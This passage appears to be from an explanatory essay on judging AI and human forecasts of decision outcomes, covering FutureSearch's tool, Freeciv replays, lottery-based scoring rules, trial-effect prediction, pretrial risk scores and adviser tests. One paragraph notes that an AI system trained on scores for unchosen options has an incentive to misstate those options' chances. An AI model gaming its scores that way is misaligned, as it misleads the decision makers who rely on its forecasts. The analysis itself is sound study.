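FutureSearch says these conditions come from practice, not theory, but theory also gives a reason to expect some of them to help. A choice is misleading evidence when it reveals something the forecaster didn't already know. If the decider has disclosed everything relevant and decides at once, the choice reveals little. The economist Robin Hanson, who in 1999 proposed using markets to advise on decisions, describes a similar problem in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Prices can mislead when traders set them before new information comes out and influences the decision.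 Deciding soon leaves less time for such information to emerge.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose the accountant is exhausted and doesn't mention it. Exhaustion makes her more likely to leave and may also make her first year in a new job go badly. An AI that reasons about the kind of person who leaves would then attribute some of the effects of her exhaustion to the move.

Congress does not meet the first condition, and FutureSearch states that it did not fix the pause example. *Forecast a Decision*, in the company's documentation, is less cautious and recommends the tool whenever the "if" is someone's decision, including a regulator's or a government's. A policymaker who followed that advice could use decision forecasts on the same question that the company used to show why forecasts mislead.

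The main demonstration is in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, for which a FutureSearch employee ran the forecaster on 18 funding proposals from AI safety projects, at three donation levels each. For ControlAI, a campaign group, it estimated the chance that 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the United States would back the group's campaign statements by the end of 2028. The estimate was 39% with no donation, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. For the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, the full grant raised the forecast chance of two citations in official proceedings only from 78% to 81%.

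If these numbers are right, a donor could use them to see where money would change the most. But the outcomes are not due until the end of 2028, and at most 18 of the 54 probabilities can resolve, because each project will receive only one of the three amounts from that donor. According to the documentation, the published run included no facts about the donor, so it only partly met FutureSearch's second condition.

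### From ordinary questions to causal ones

FutureSearch offers two reasons to trust the forecasts. One is that its staff have read the forecaster's reasoning, and it seems to them to work as well as a great human forecaster's advice. Reading the reasoning is a sensible way to catch mistakes like the one in the pause example, since Opus 5 stated that it was inferring a shock. But it is a poor way to check the size of an effect, because a reader can confirm that the ControlAI forecast treats the donation as a cause without knowing whether the gain should be 31 points or 5.

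The other reason is the forecaster's track record on ordinary questions. That record is some evidence, because a forecaster who knows nothing about parliamentarians will not know what a campaign can achieve with $1 million. But suppose two forecasters both give ControlAI a 39% chance without the donation, while one gives it 70% with the donation and the other 41%. If the donor never gives, only the 39% forecasts can be scored, so the two get identical scores, however many such questions they answer. To support its inference, FutureSearch would need to compare decision forecasts with measured effects, and it reports no such comparison.

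Skill at ordinary forecasting questions does not seem to carry over automatically to conditional ones. Alexander reports that some AI systems did worse on the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional questions than on ordinary ones, seemingly in part because they misunderstood the conditional questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions in November 2026, but would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. A new benchmark should give a better measure within a few months, but it also uses conditional questions, so even a perfect score would not show whether AI can predict what a decision will cause.

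More direct evidence comes from a different kind of model, which predicts future sales from a history of numbers, such as prices and sales, and a planned future price. Companies are tempted to enter two price plans and treat the difference between the forecasts as the effect of the price. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) tested whether four such models can support that use. It used artificial data in which a third factor drove both the input and the outcome, as a holiday season might drive both prices and sales. It also gave each model histories in which the input varied at random. The true effect was the same in both cases, so a model that estimated it correctly would produce the same estimate from both.

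None of the four models did. With the third factor hidden, the answers from one of them, Chronos-2, differed by 0.77 on average where the true effect was 1. Hiding the factor makes the task partly unfair, so Bai also supplied it, including its future values. An ordinary regression then found the true effect, but all four models still gave different answers for the two kinds of history.

Bai then trained models briefly on artificial examples of interventions. The best recipe cut the gap between the two answers by 52–61% and made ordinary forecasts only 1–3% less accurate. So two versions of a model can have nearly the same forecasting record but give very different causal answers, and a customer could not tell from the record which version they had. Language models may do better than these because they can reason in words about why somebody made a choice, as Opus 5 did. Researchers have found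 three ways to test whether they do so reliably.

### Replaying a game with one change

*WhatIf-Bench* (2026) notes that researchers who study cause and effect have long tested their methods on simulators, where they can compute the effect of any change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applies the idea to general-purpose AI models, using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight. A forecaster reads a report on a game at turn 60, with about 300 lines of text and six maps, and answers questions about later turns, up to turn 270. The computer then plays on and scores the answers. The main set has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 about quantities.

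For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game at turn 60, change one thing and let the copy run. They either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. That is a large sum, since the richest civilisation in the sample report had 455 gold.

The copying matters for the government switch because a civilisation normally has to discover the technology for a republic before it can become one, so becoming a republic is a sign of scientific progress as well as a possible cause of it. When the researchers impose the switch, it is not evidence about the civilisation's past. They plan to measure the conditional version separately by checking how republics fare across many untouched games, but the first release does not include this.

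Lee and colleagues gave nine models the same questions with and without news of the change, and scored both sets of forecasts against the changed game. The news improved every model's average score, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. This is an easy test to pass, because some questions ask about the treasury itself, and a model can improve its answers to those by adding 500.

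Lee and colleagues also ran a placebo control on Claude Opus 4.5. With an "if" clause that changed nothing, its Brier score was 0.165, almost the same as the 0.169 it got with no clause. With the real switch to a republic, the score worsened to 0.360. They take this as evidence that the model was responding to the content of the change, not just to the word "if". That seems right, but 0.360 is also worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The news may have improved the forecasts, as the other comparison found, but they were still very bad.

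Lee and colleagues call these causal tests demonstrations and say they are too small to serve as a full benchmark. Freeciv is a simplified world with fixed rules and scripted computer opponents, so skill at the game may not transfer to situations where people adapt. The human comparison is also weak because it had only ten participants, and their average forecast was no better than assigning equal probability to each possible answer.

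A single replay mixes the effect of the change with luck, but the researchers should be able to fix this easily by playing each version many times with different random numbers. If a civilisation survived in 600 of 1,000 games with the gold and 450 of 1,000 without it, the effect would be 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2. Nobody can measure the effect of a real decision on a single company or person this precisely. Alexander argues that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in Freeciv and the real world, even though the real world is harder to forecast. If so, a model that answers ordinary questions in the game well but causal ones badly should not be trusted on causal questions elsewhere without other evidence.

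### Letting chance make some of the choices

Outside a simulator, forecasts for rejected options can never be checked, which gives an adviser a reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert knows that solar's chance is 1/3 and agrees with the market about wind. The company will pick whichever option looks better and pay the expert for improving that option's forecast.

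If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because they had nothing to add to the wind forecast. If the expert says that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for having corrected the solar forecast. The lie about wind doesn't lower the expert's score because nobody finds out how wind would have done. An AI system trained to maximise such scores would have the same incentive.

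Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring system can rule this out in such a market only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts say. The decision maker picks by a lottery that can favour the better-looking option heavily, and divides the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. This is inverse-probability weighting. If R(a) is the probability of choosing option a and S(a) is the expected score for its forecast, the adviser's total expected score is

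Σ R(a) × S(a) / R(a) = Σ S(a)

Options that are less likely to be chosen carry extra weight in the scoring, which cancels out their lower chance of being tried. The adviser therefore expects the same score as if every option had been tried, and gains nothing by steering the choice. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to an overworked teaching assistant who marks only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

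Suppose an adviser tells people like the accountant that they have a 70% chance of a good year if they leave and 40% if they stay, and both numbers are correct. A lottery gives each person a 95% chance of moving to the new job and a 5% chance of staying in the old one. The table shows how much better the adviser's Brier score is than that of someone who always forecasts 50%.

| Result | Probability | Improvement | Improvement after dividing |
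|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves, good year | 66.5% | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Leaves, bad year | 28.5% | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| Stays, good year | 2% | −0.11 | −2.2 |
| Stays, bad year | 3% | +0.09 | +1.8 |

The last column averages 0.05, which correctly combines an improvement of 0.04 on the forecast for leaving with 0.01 on the forecast for staying. But the rare cases in which someone stays count 20 times, so the scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.48. By the standards used earlier for telling an adviser from a coin, showing that this adviser beats the person who always says 50% takes about 718 decisions. It would take about 136 if both outcomes were visible each time.

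Using the lottery also means deliberately making some people worse off. Each person kept in the old job is 30 percentage points less likely to have a good year. The next table compares the burden of reaching the same level of evidence with different lotteries.

| Lottery | Decisions needed | People who get the worse option | Good years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 274 | 137 | 41 |
| 95/5 | 718 | 36 | 11 |
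| 99/1 | 3,149 | 31 | 9 |

Going from 50/50 to 95/5 spares many people. Going on to 99/1 spares hardly anyone and takes more than four times as many decisions.

The accountant is unlikely to let a lottery replace her choice on something this important, even one time in twenty. Chen and colleagues concede that a decision maker's promise to risk choosing options known to be bad may not be credible. The method suits organisations that make many similar decisions and are nearly indifferent on some of them. For example, a foundation could draw lots among borderline grant proposals and so begin a track record for decision forecasts.

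Chen and colleagues also describe how a company can avoid the lottery by asking a single expert for a recommendation and paying them a share of the profit. The expert then wants what the company wants, and the company can always follow the advice. This solves the incentive problem but does little to verify the expert's track record, because a profit on wind does not show whether solar would have earned more.

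### Forecasting the results of experiments

Others have already run many randomised trials, so researchers can ask a model to predict the average effect in one of them and compare the prediction with the result.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports an early large test. It covered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects in all. In such experiments, groups of people typically read different messages and then answer questions. The researchers had GPT-4 play many different respondents and compared its average answers across the groups. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

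A high correlation shows that a model ranks effects well, but the model can still get their size wrong. A model that predicted exactly double every true effect would have a perfect correlation but would make every programme look twice as cost-effective as it is. The later version of the study, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, reports that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. GPT-4's correlations were also lower on a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those of pooled experts.

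Survey answers are very different from the effects of a career choice or a policy. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test in which GPT-4 picked the right outcome of economics field experiments about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies about gender and studies conducted outside Western countries. The experiments were already published, so some of the results may have been in GPT-4's training data.

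The best test so far is in Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). Economists often register the design of a trial publicly before they have results. Vivalt gave models these plans and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The test used only papers whose results came out after the model's training data ended, and the models had no web access. The final sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of which report randomised trials.

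The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered the 862 questions from papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. In a job-training trial where monthly earnings have a standard deviation of $2,000, that would be about $106. Predicting the average effect from the other papers would give a median error of 0.082, or $164. Astra's mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting that average and 0.040 for predicting no effect every time.

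The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a policymaker could use the width of the ranges to decide which forecasts to rely on and which programmes to test first.

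Leaked results seem unlikely to explain much of this. When Vivalt removed the papers that each model had predicted best, up to about half the sample, the models still beat the average of the remaining papers. Selection is a bigger worry. Vivalt drew 14,103 questions from the trial plans but could use only about a tenth of them, mostly because the papers did not report a matching result. Trials with detailed public plans may also be easier to predict. Vivalt compared the models with simple rules and past studies, not with people forecasting the same trials, so the results do not show whether an official should prefer the model's estimate to their own. But an official with no relevant study to consult should probably give the model's estimate considerable weight.

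These results are much better evidence for causal advice than a high place in a forecasting tournament, but they have two gaps. One is that they mostly concern average effects, whereas personal advice depends on how effects differ between people. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. GPT-4 is a much older model, but the accountant would want to see the same comparison for a current one.

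Vivalt's test also wouldn't penalise a model for the mistake in the pause example, confusing P(Y|X) with P(Y|do(X)). The two are equal in a randomised trial because chance decides who gets the treatment, so getting it doesn't depend on what a person is like. FutureSearch or anyone else could check for the confusion by hiding the trial's design, describing the treatment as something a person is choosing for their own reasons, and asking the model for the outcome with and without it. Answers that still matched the trial's results would be evidence that the model can set those reasons aside.

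## Pretrial release and the outcomes nobody sees

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, based largely on a forecast of what the person will do if released. A large court makes many thousands of these decisions a year, and missed court dates and new arrests appear in official records within months. Researchers can use these records to build a track record, but only for forecasts about people who were released. When a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have offended.

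Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in their 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is the recorded outcome that researchers score a prediction against. The labels are selective because the judges' decisions determine which ones exist.

### Why released defendants are a misleading sample

Suppose 100 defendants have identical criminal records. The judge hears in court that 50 of them have a family and a job to go back to. The judge releases those 50 and detains the rest.

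| | Defendants | Would offend if released | Outcome on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family and job, released | 50 | 5 | Yes |
| Neither, detained | 50 | 25 | No |

A researcher who has only the records sees 50 releases and 5 offences. An algorithm trained on them will estimate a 10% risk for all 100 people, and a test on the released defendants will match that estimate exactly. The judge will seem to have jailed 50 people who were no more dangerous than the 50 who went free. If the court released everyone on the algorithm's advice, there would be 30 offences, three times as many as predicted.

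*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring unrecorded information of this kind produces misleading evaluations. It also notes that computer scientists' earlier methods for selective labels assumed that no relevant information outside the data had influenced past decisions.

The gap in the records matters only where the algorithm is more lenient than the human. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. When the AI system would have refused a loan that a loan officer approved, the repayment records showed which was right. When the system would have approved a loan that the officer refused, there was no repayment record to check.

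### Strict and lenient judges in New York City

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used this asymmetry in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They had records on more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to return to court. They counted failing to return as a crime. Cases there reach judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see a similar mix of defendants.

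Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail to return, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to return. The algorithm then detains the ten people it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. If seven of those ten were among the 18, then 11 of the remaining 80 fail to return. That is three fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people detained. Every outcome in this calculation is on record, because the algorithm chooses only among people whom the lenient judge released.

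*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls this method "contraction" and describes it as a heuristic. Its weakness is that the lenient judge still chose the first ten people to detain. If that judge is unusually good at spotting danger from what happens in the courtroom, the algorithm gets credit for that skill, so the comparison is between a strict judge and a lenient judge helped by the algorithm.

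Contraction alone cannot establish the best-known numbers from the New York study. In one simulation, using the algorithm's ranking reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Both results require releasing some people whom the judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate what those people would have done, which is the step that goes wrong in the table above. The gains may well be real, but their size depends on how much the judges knew that was not in the data.

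Critics could also object that judges may have had aims other than court attendance. If a judge releases a harmless person who tends to miss appointments and detains a dangerous one who never does, both decisions look like mistakes when judged by attendance alone. Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated this objection and reported that every category of crime fell in their simulations, including violent crime, and that the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities. That answers the objection for the aims they could measure, but a judge may also want to keep a single parent at home, which the data would not show.

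The economist Ashesh Rambachan later dealt with both objections by testing whether any consistent set of aims, combined with any private information, could explain a judge's decisions. For at least 20% of New York City judges, none could, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. So some judges do make systematic mistakes. Advice from an algorithm might not correct those mistakes, since a judge can ignore good advice or follow it in the wrong cases.

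### The Dane County experiment

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested whether such advice helps. The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system that courts in more than 25 states use. It uses the defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history to give scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, plus a warning flag for violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

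The judge chooses between cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money to go free, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Some people pay the bail and leave, while others with a signature bond stay in custody because, for example, the immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them, so the judge's choice does not fully determine who is jailed. In place of the wrongful detentions in the earlier examples, the error here is therefore needless bail, meaning cash bail for someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. The opposite error is a missed offender, someone who gets a signature bond and then offends.

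The researchers had PSA scores for all 1,891 first-arrest cases in the data, but whether the judge saw them was decided at random. The judge saw them in 948 cases and not in the other 943. In a talk on the trial, Imai (2025) lists other information a judge may have, including a police officer's affidavit about the arrest and anything the defence lawyer mentions about family and work. None of this is in the data, so it would be unsafe to use a method that assumes such information had no effect on the judge's decisions.

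### How the unknown total cancels

Nobody can count the needless bail decisions in either group, but the difference between the groups can still be calculated. Everyone who would not offend on a signature bond either gets one or gets needless bail. If N is the share of all defendants who would not offend, then

needless bail = N − (share released who did not offend)

The last term is on record. N is unknown, but because chance decided which cases came with scores, N is the same in both groups apart from random variation. Suppose that 70% of defendants are released and do not offend when the judge decides alone, and 73% when the judge sees the scores. The difference in needless bail is

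(N − 73%) − (N − 70%) = −3 percentage points

| If N is | Needless bail without scores | Needless bail with scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5% | 2% | −3 points |
| 80% | 10% | 7% | −3 points |
| 85% | 15% | 12% | −3 points |

Missed offenders are on record in both groups, so researchers can count them. Adding the two differences shows whether the scores reduced mistakes overall, even though the judge's total number of mistakes remains unknown. Anyone who thinks one kind of error is worse can give it more weight before adding. D'Amour points out that the answer depends only on the share of defendants released and the share who were released and went on to offend. Courts and lenders already collect both figures, so the method needs a random draw but no new kind of data.

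The cancellation also requires that the scores affect defendants only through the judge's decision. It could fail if a judge told a defendant about a bad score and the defendant behaved differently as a result. Scores in some cases also must not influence decisions in others. A judge who has seen hundreds of scores might start to guess the ones that aren't shown, which would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited the analysis to first arrests to make such spillovers less likely, and they cite earlier evidence from the trial that is consistent with no spillovers.

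### What the scores changed

The judge released 705 people on signature bonds in each group, 74.8% of the cases without scores and 74.4% of those with them. According to Shin's *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the share of all cases in which someone was released and then committed a new crime of any kind was 1.9 percentage points higher when the judge saw the scores. Since the judge also released 0.4 points fewer people, the share of cases in which someone was released and did not offend fell by 2.3 points. The share in which the judge imposed bail on someone who would not have offended must have risen by the same amount.

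Adjusting for chance differences between the groups changes these estimates only slightly. The intervals below follow from Shin's standard errors.

| Effect of seeing the scores | Estimate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed offenders | +1.8 | −1.8 to +5.4 |
| Needless bail | +2.4 | −1.9 to +6.7 |
| All errors | +4.2 | −2.8 to +11.2 |

Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the scores did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and they found the same for missed court dates and violent crimes. The data rule out a large improvement but not a reduction of two or three errors per 100 cases, which would still be valuable. A study would need about 21,000 cases, eleven times as many as the researchers had, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change.

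The effect was weak partly because the judge changed few decisions. The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in 69.9% of cases without the scores and 75.5% with them. Even if the judge only ever moved towards the recommendation, and every move corrected a mistake, errors would have fallen by only about 5.6 percentage points. The trial therefore measures how useful the advice was to a judge who seldom changed a decision because of it, rather than how good the advice was.

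The results are also provisional. Shin says the data cover half the trial's cases and half the planned follow-up period and are there to illustrate the method, so the results do not settle how well the PSA works.

### Bounds on an algorithm acting alone

The PSA never set bail on its own in Dane County, but its recommendation is on file for every case, so researchers can study how well its recommendations would have worked. Among the cases where the judge didn't see the PSA's scores, its recommendation differed from the judge's decision in 284. In 195 of these, the PSA recommended cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond, and the records show whether the defendant offended. In the other 89, the judge set cash bail for someone the PSA recommended for a signature bond, so nobody knows what that person would have done if released on one.

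Without further assumptions, researchers can only work out the two extremes for those 89 cases, which make up 9.4% of the group. If none of the 89 would have offended, the PSA was right every time and the judge was wrong, and the reverse is true if all of them would have. Any answer in between is also possible.

The second group of cases narrows the range. Suppose the PSA would release 64 of every 100 defendants, and consider what the judge did with those 64 in each group:

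| | Released, no offence | Released, offended | Given bail, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without scores | 45 | 9 | 10 |
| With scores | 49 | 8 | 7 |

The two groups are alike on average, so at least 49 of the 64 would not offend and at least 9 would. That leaves only 6 unknown, fewer than either group leaves alone. D'Amour notes that this gives a tighter range than the earlier approach of comparing an algorithm with the single most lenient human system.

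With the real data, letting the PSA decide alone would have produced between 6.7 and 12.7 points more needless bail than the judge did without scores. The effect on missed offenders would have been somewhere between a 4.0-point fall and a 2.0-point rise. In total, the PSA would have made between 2.7 and 14.7 points more errors, before allowing for sampling error. So the PSA was too harsh, since it would have produced more needless bail even under the most favourable assumption about the unseen outcomes.

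Whether that makes the judge better depends on how bad each error is. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly preferable if a missed offender was considered at most about three times as bad as a needless bail decision. Many people would put the ratio much higher, and the trial does not settle the question for them. The PSA was not clearly preferable at any ratio the researchers tried, from 1:100 to 100:1.

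The same calculation works for any adviser that can give a recommendation on the old cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried it on Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. They gave the model the twelve facts that go into the PSA and asked it to act as a Dane County judge and choose between release and cash bail. It recommended considerably more needless bail than the judge imposed, for every outcome and every subgroup, with no significant difference in missed offenders.

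This result shows little about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. It also comes from a single prompt, and Llama 3 had neither the affidavit nor the defence lawyer's account. The data are public, so rerunning the test with a current model would be easy, but that model may have been trained on them. A more lenient model would also be harder to judge. If it recommended release for everyone, the cases with unknown outcomes would include nearly everyone who got bail, about a quarter of the total.

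Better statistics cannot remove the range entirely. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives ranges when judges may have seen relevant information that is missing from the data. It gives a single number only by assuming that judges saw nothing else relevant and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release.

### When the judge should follow the score

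Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a rule on when to defer to the PSA. They set a cautious standard, under which the judge's decision stands unless the PSA would do better even if the unseen outcomes were all as unfavorable to it as possible. For new crimes, the best rule they found was to follow the PSA only when it raised the violence flag and its other two scores were fairly high. Even then, the guaranteed improvement was about 0.4 errors per 100 cases. Because the search included the option of never following the PSA, the best rule's measured improvement could not have been below zero, and a gain this small may be luck.

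The standard seems right for high stakes, because it makes the adviser prove its advantage before anyone defers to it. But a good but lenient adviser might never qualify, since its best recommendations would be the ones nobody had tried.

### Many similar cases and one agreed outcome

The Dane County method needs many similar decisions and an agreed definition of a mistake. Bail courts make enough similar decisions, but even they have trouble defining a mistake. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out that arrests are only a proxy for crime, because people who behave the same way may be arrested at different rates depending on where they live. An algorithm could therefore score well partly by predicting where the police patrol.

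The definition also depends only on what a defendant would do on a signature bond. If a defendant would offend whether or not the judge set bail, setting bail counts as a correct decision even though it prevented nothing. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and say that accounting for outcomes both with and without bail would require stronger assumptions.

That problem is unavoidable in career advice, because the accountant's decision depends on how she would fare in both jobs. Researchers could still compare average results by randomising access to an AI adviser, but only if they first agreed on how to measure a good career.

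## Judging an adviser whose advice was not taken

The Dane County trial worked because advice was assigned to cases at random, but governments don't choose randomly whether to follow the opposition's advice. Voters see only the result of the government's plan, so the opposition can always claim that its own plan would have worked better. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) examines whether voters could work out which side is better informed from a long series of such episodes. Sometimes they can, but the methods that reveal this tend to make the decisions worse.

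In the model, a decision-maker picks one of several options in each period and an adviser names one. An observer sees both choices and how the decision-maker's option turned out. If the adviser named a different option, its result stays unknown. Either the decision-maker or the adviser is better informed, but the observer does not know which. Being better informed means having all the other's information, plus extra information useful enough that one could get better results on average.

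### Why honest choices are not enough

A government decides on a series of projects. Suppose first that the government and the opposition each choose what they think best. Rejecting a project is worth 2, and accepting it is worth 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, so a project is worth accepting when its chance of success is above 50%. Babichenko gives two situations, called world A and world B here, that would look identical to voters. Each row of the table covers a third of the projects, and the last two columns give the chance of success as the government and the opposition see it.

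| Government | Opposition's advice | World A (gov. / opp.) | World B (gov. / opp.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Reject | 40% / 0% | 40% / 40% |
| Rejects | Accept | 40% / 80% | 40% / 60% |
| Accepts | Accept | 80% / 80% | 80% / 60% |

In world A the opposition is better informed. The government gives a 40% chance of success to a mixture of hopeless and promising projects that the opposition can tell apart. In world B the government is better informed, and the opposition gives a 60% chance to a mixture of good and poor projects. In both worlds, voters see the same choices, and 80% of the accepted projects succeed.

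The worlds differ on the disputed projects, in the middle row. Taking the opposition's advice on one of them would gain 0.6 on average in world A and lose 0.2 in world B. But the government rejects all of them, so more data of the same kind would never help distinguish the two worlds. Bail records similarly can't show what people whom judges detained would have done if released.

### A test for two sides that want to win

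Babichenko then considers the opposite extreme, in which both sides care only about being judged the better informed, not about results. The observer uses a scoring test, which assigns a number to each period's choices and result and averages the numbers. The decision-maker wins if the average is positive, and the adviser wins if it is negative. A rule fixed in advance determines the winner if the average is zero.

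If both sides commit to their choices at the same moment, one such test always identifies the better-informed side in the long run. With n options, and u as the result of the decision-maker's option (on a scale where the worst result is worth at least 1), the score is

s = u if both named the same option

s = −u / (n − 1) if they named different options

and the decision-maker wins ties. The decision-maker is therefore trying to match the adviser, and the adviser is trying not to be matched. Dividing by n − 1 makes up for the fact that matching gets harder as the number of options grows. With two options this is the children's game of matching pennies, except that the stake depends on what the decision-maker picks.

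A simple example shows how knowledge can help the adviser win this game. Suppose one option is worth 9 and the other 1, and only the adviser knows which is which. The adviser names the worse one every time. A decision-maker who picks the better one fails to match and scores −9, and one who picks the worse one matches and scores +1. Without information, the decision-maker picks the better option half the time whatever they do, so they average −4 and the adviser wins.

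Now suppose that only the decision-maker knows which option is better. They can pick the better option one time in ten. If the adviser names the better option, its expected score is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. If it names the worse one, its expected score is −0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0. The adviser therefore can't change its expected score by changing its advice, and a tie counts in the decision-maker's favour.

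So a test can succeed when both sides are scheming even though it fails when both are honest. This is seemingly because a decision-maker in this game has to try every option some of the time, much as under the lottery in a decision scoring rule, so every option's results are eventually seen.

In a version for a limited number of decisions, T, the decision-maker wins if the total score is at least −T^(3/4), which allows for some bad luck. In the example, a fully informed decision-maker facing an adviser who guesses would still lose about 15% of the time after 100 decisions and about 3% after 1,000.

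### What the test does to the decisions

Babichenko illustrates the welfare lost under the test with a case where everyone already knows that option 1 is worth K and option 2 is worth 1. Under the test, the decision-maker takes option 1 with probability 1/(K + 1). If K is 9, that is one time in ten, so average welfare is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. Always taking option 1 would give 9, and tossing a coin would give 5. The adviser recommends each option half the time, although everyone knows that option 2 is much worse.

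A better scoring formula would be of limited help. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half of the attainable welfare, even though a coin toss already guarantees half.

An extreme project shows where the limit comes from. Suppose that rejecting it is worth 100, and accepting it is worth 1,000,000 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. The government should reject the project if success is impossible, but accept it if the chance of success is 1%, because accepting is then worth about 10,000 on average. Under any scoring test that works, however, the decision-maker's incentives change gradually with the probability, so a rise from 0% to 1% can hardly make the decision-maker more willing to accept. If the decision-maker accepts a share r of the time in both cases, it gets about r of the attainable welfare when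 accepting is right and about 1 − r when rejecting is right, so in one of the two cases it gets no more than about half.

The limit applies to tests that treat every period alike. Babichenko also describes a test that compares the two sides only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. In the other periods, good results slightly raise the decision-maker's chance of winning, which gives it a reason to choose well. The contest then uses only 100 of the first 10,000 decisions, and the share keeps falling. In exchange, the observer accepts a small chance of a wrong verdict, which seems much better than losing half the welfare. But even a hundred deliberately distorted decisions would be hard for a government to accept if some of them are about wars.

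### When one side sees the other's choice first

Opposition parties usually respond to what a government has already done. If either side can see the other's choice before making its own, no scoring test works in general, even if the same situation repeats forever. This is partly because judging which option is better requires comparing the results of both, but the score can use only the result of the option taken.

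That difficulty disappears when one of the results is known in advance. In the project example, a rejection is always worth 2, so an accepted project shows how both options would have turned out. A scoring test then works, provided the opposition gives its advice first. Rejected projects score zero. An accepted project worth u scores 2 − u if the opposition said accept and u − 2 if it said reject, which is how much worse the opposition's advice was than the alternative. The government wins if the average score is above zero, and the opposition wins otherwise.

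An opposition that knows more than the government can give its best advice every time. The government then cannot identify the projects on which that advice is wrong, so it cannot push the average above zero. If the government knows more, it can identify them, and the table shows its best strategy when it knows exactly how each project would go.

| Opposition says | Project would | Government | Score |
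|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Succeed | Rejects | 0 |
| Accept | Fail | Accepts | +1 |
| Reject | Succeed | Accepts | +1 |
| Reject | Fail | Rejects | 0 |

The government proves its superior knowledge by accepting bad projects to embarrass the opposition and rejecting good ones that both sides favour. If the four rows are equally common, its decisions are worth 2 on average, the same as if it rejected every project, when it could have averaged 2.5.

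Even this test fails if the government moves first. Suppose the government lost points to the opposition whenever it rejected a project and the opposition replied "accept". An opposition that knew nothing could reply "accept" every time, and would either collect the points or deter the government from rejecting anything. Rejections therefore can't be penalized, so a government that knows nothing can reject every project and never lose. The opposition may know that a rejected project was excellent, but it has no way to prove it.

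More elaborate tests do not fully solve this. Babichenko proves that when the decision-maker moves first, no test can both identify the better-informed side and lead the decision-maker to choose well every time, provided the resulting game has an equilibrium. An ignorant adviser can always imitate one whose extra knowledge concerns only the rejected projects, because the results of those projects are never observed.

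### Experts who give probabilities

Economists and statisticians have studied a similar question about forecasters. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On Comparison Of Experts*, trace this work to a calibration test that Dawid proposed in 1982. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other number. Someone who knows the true probabilities will pass in the long run, but Foster and Vohra showed that someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass by choosing forecasts partly at random.

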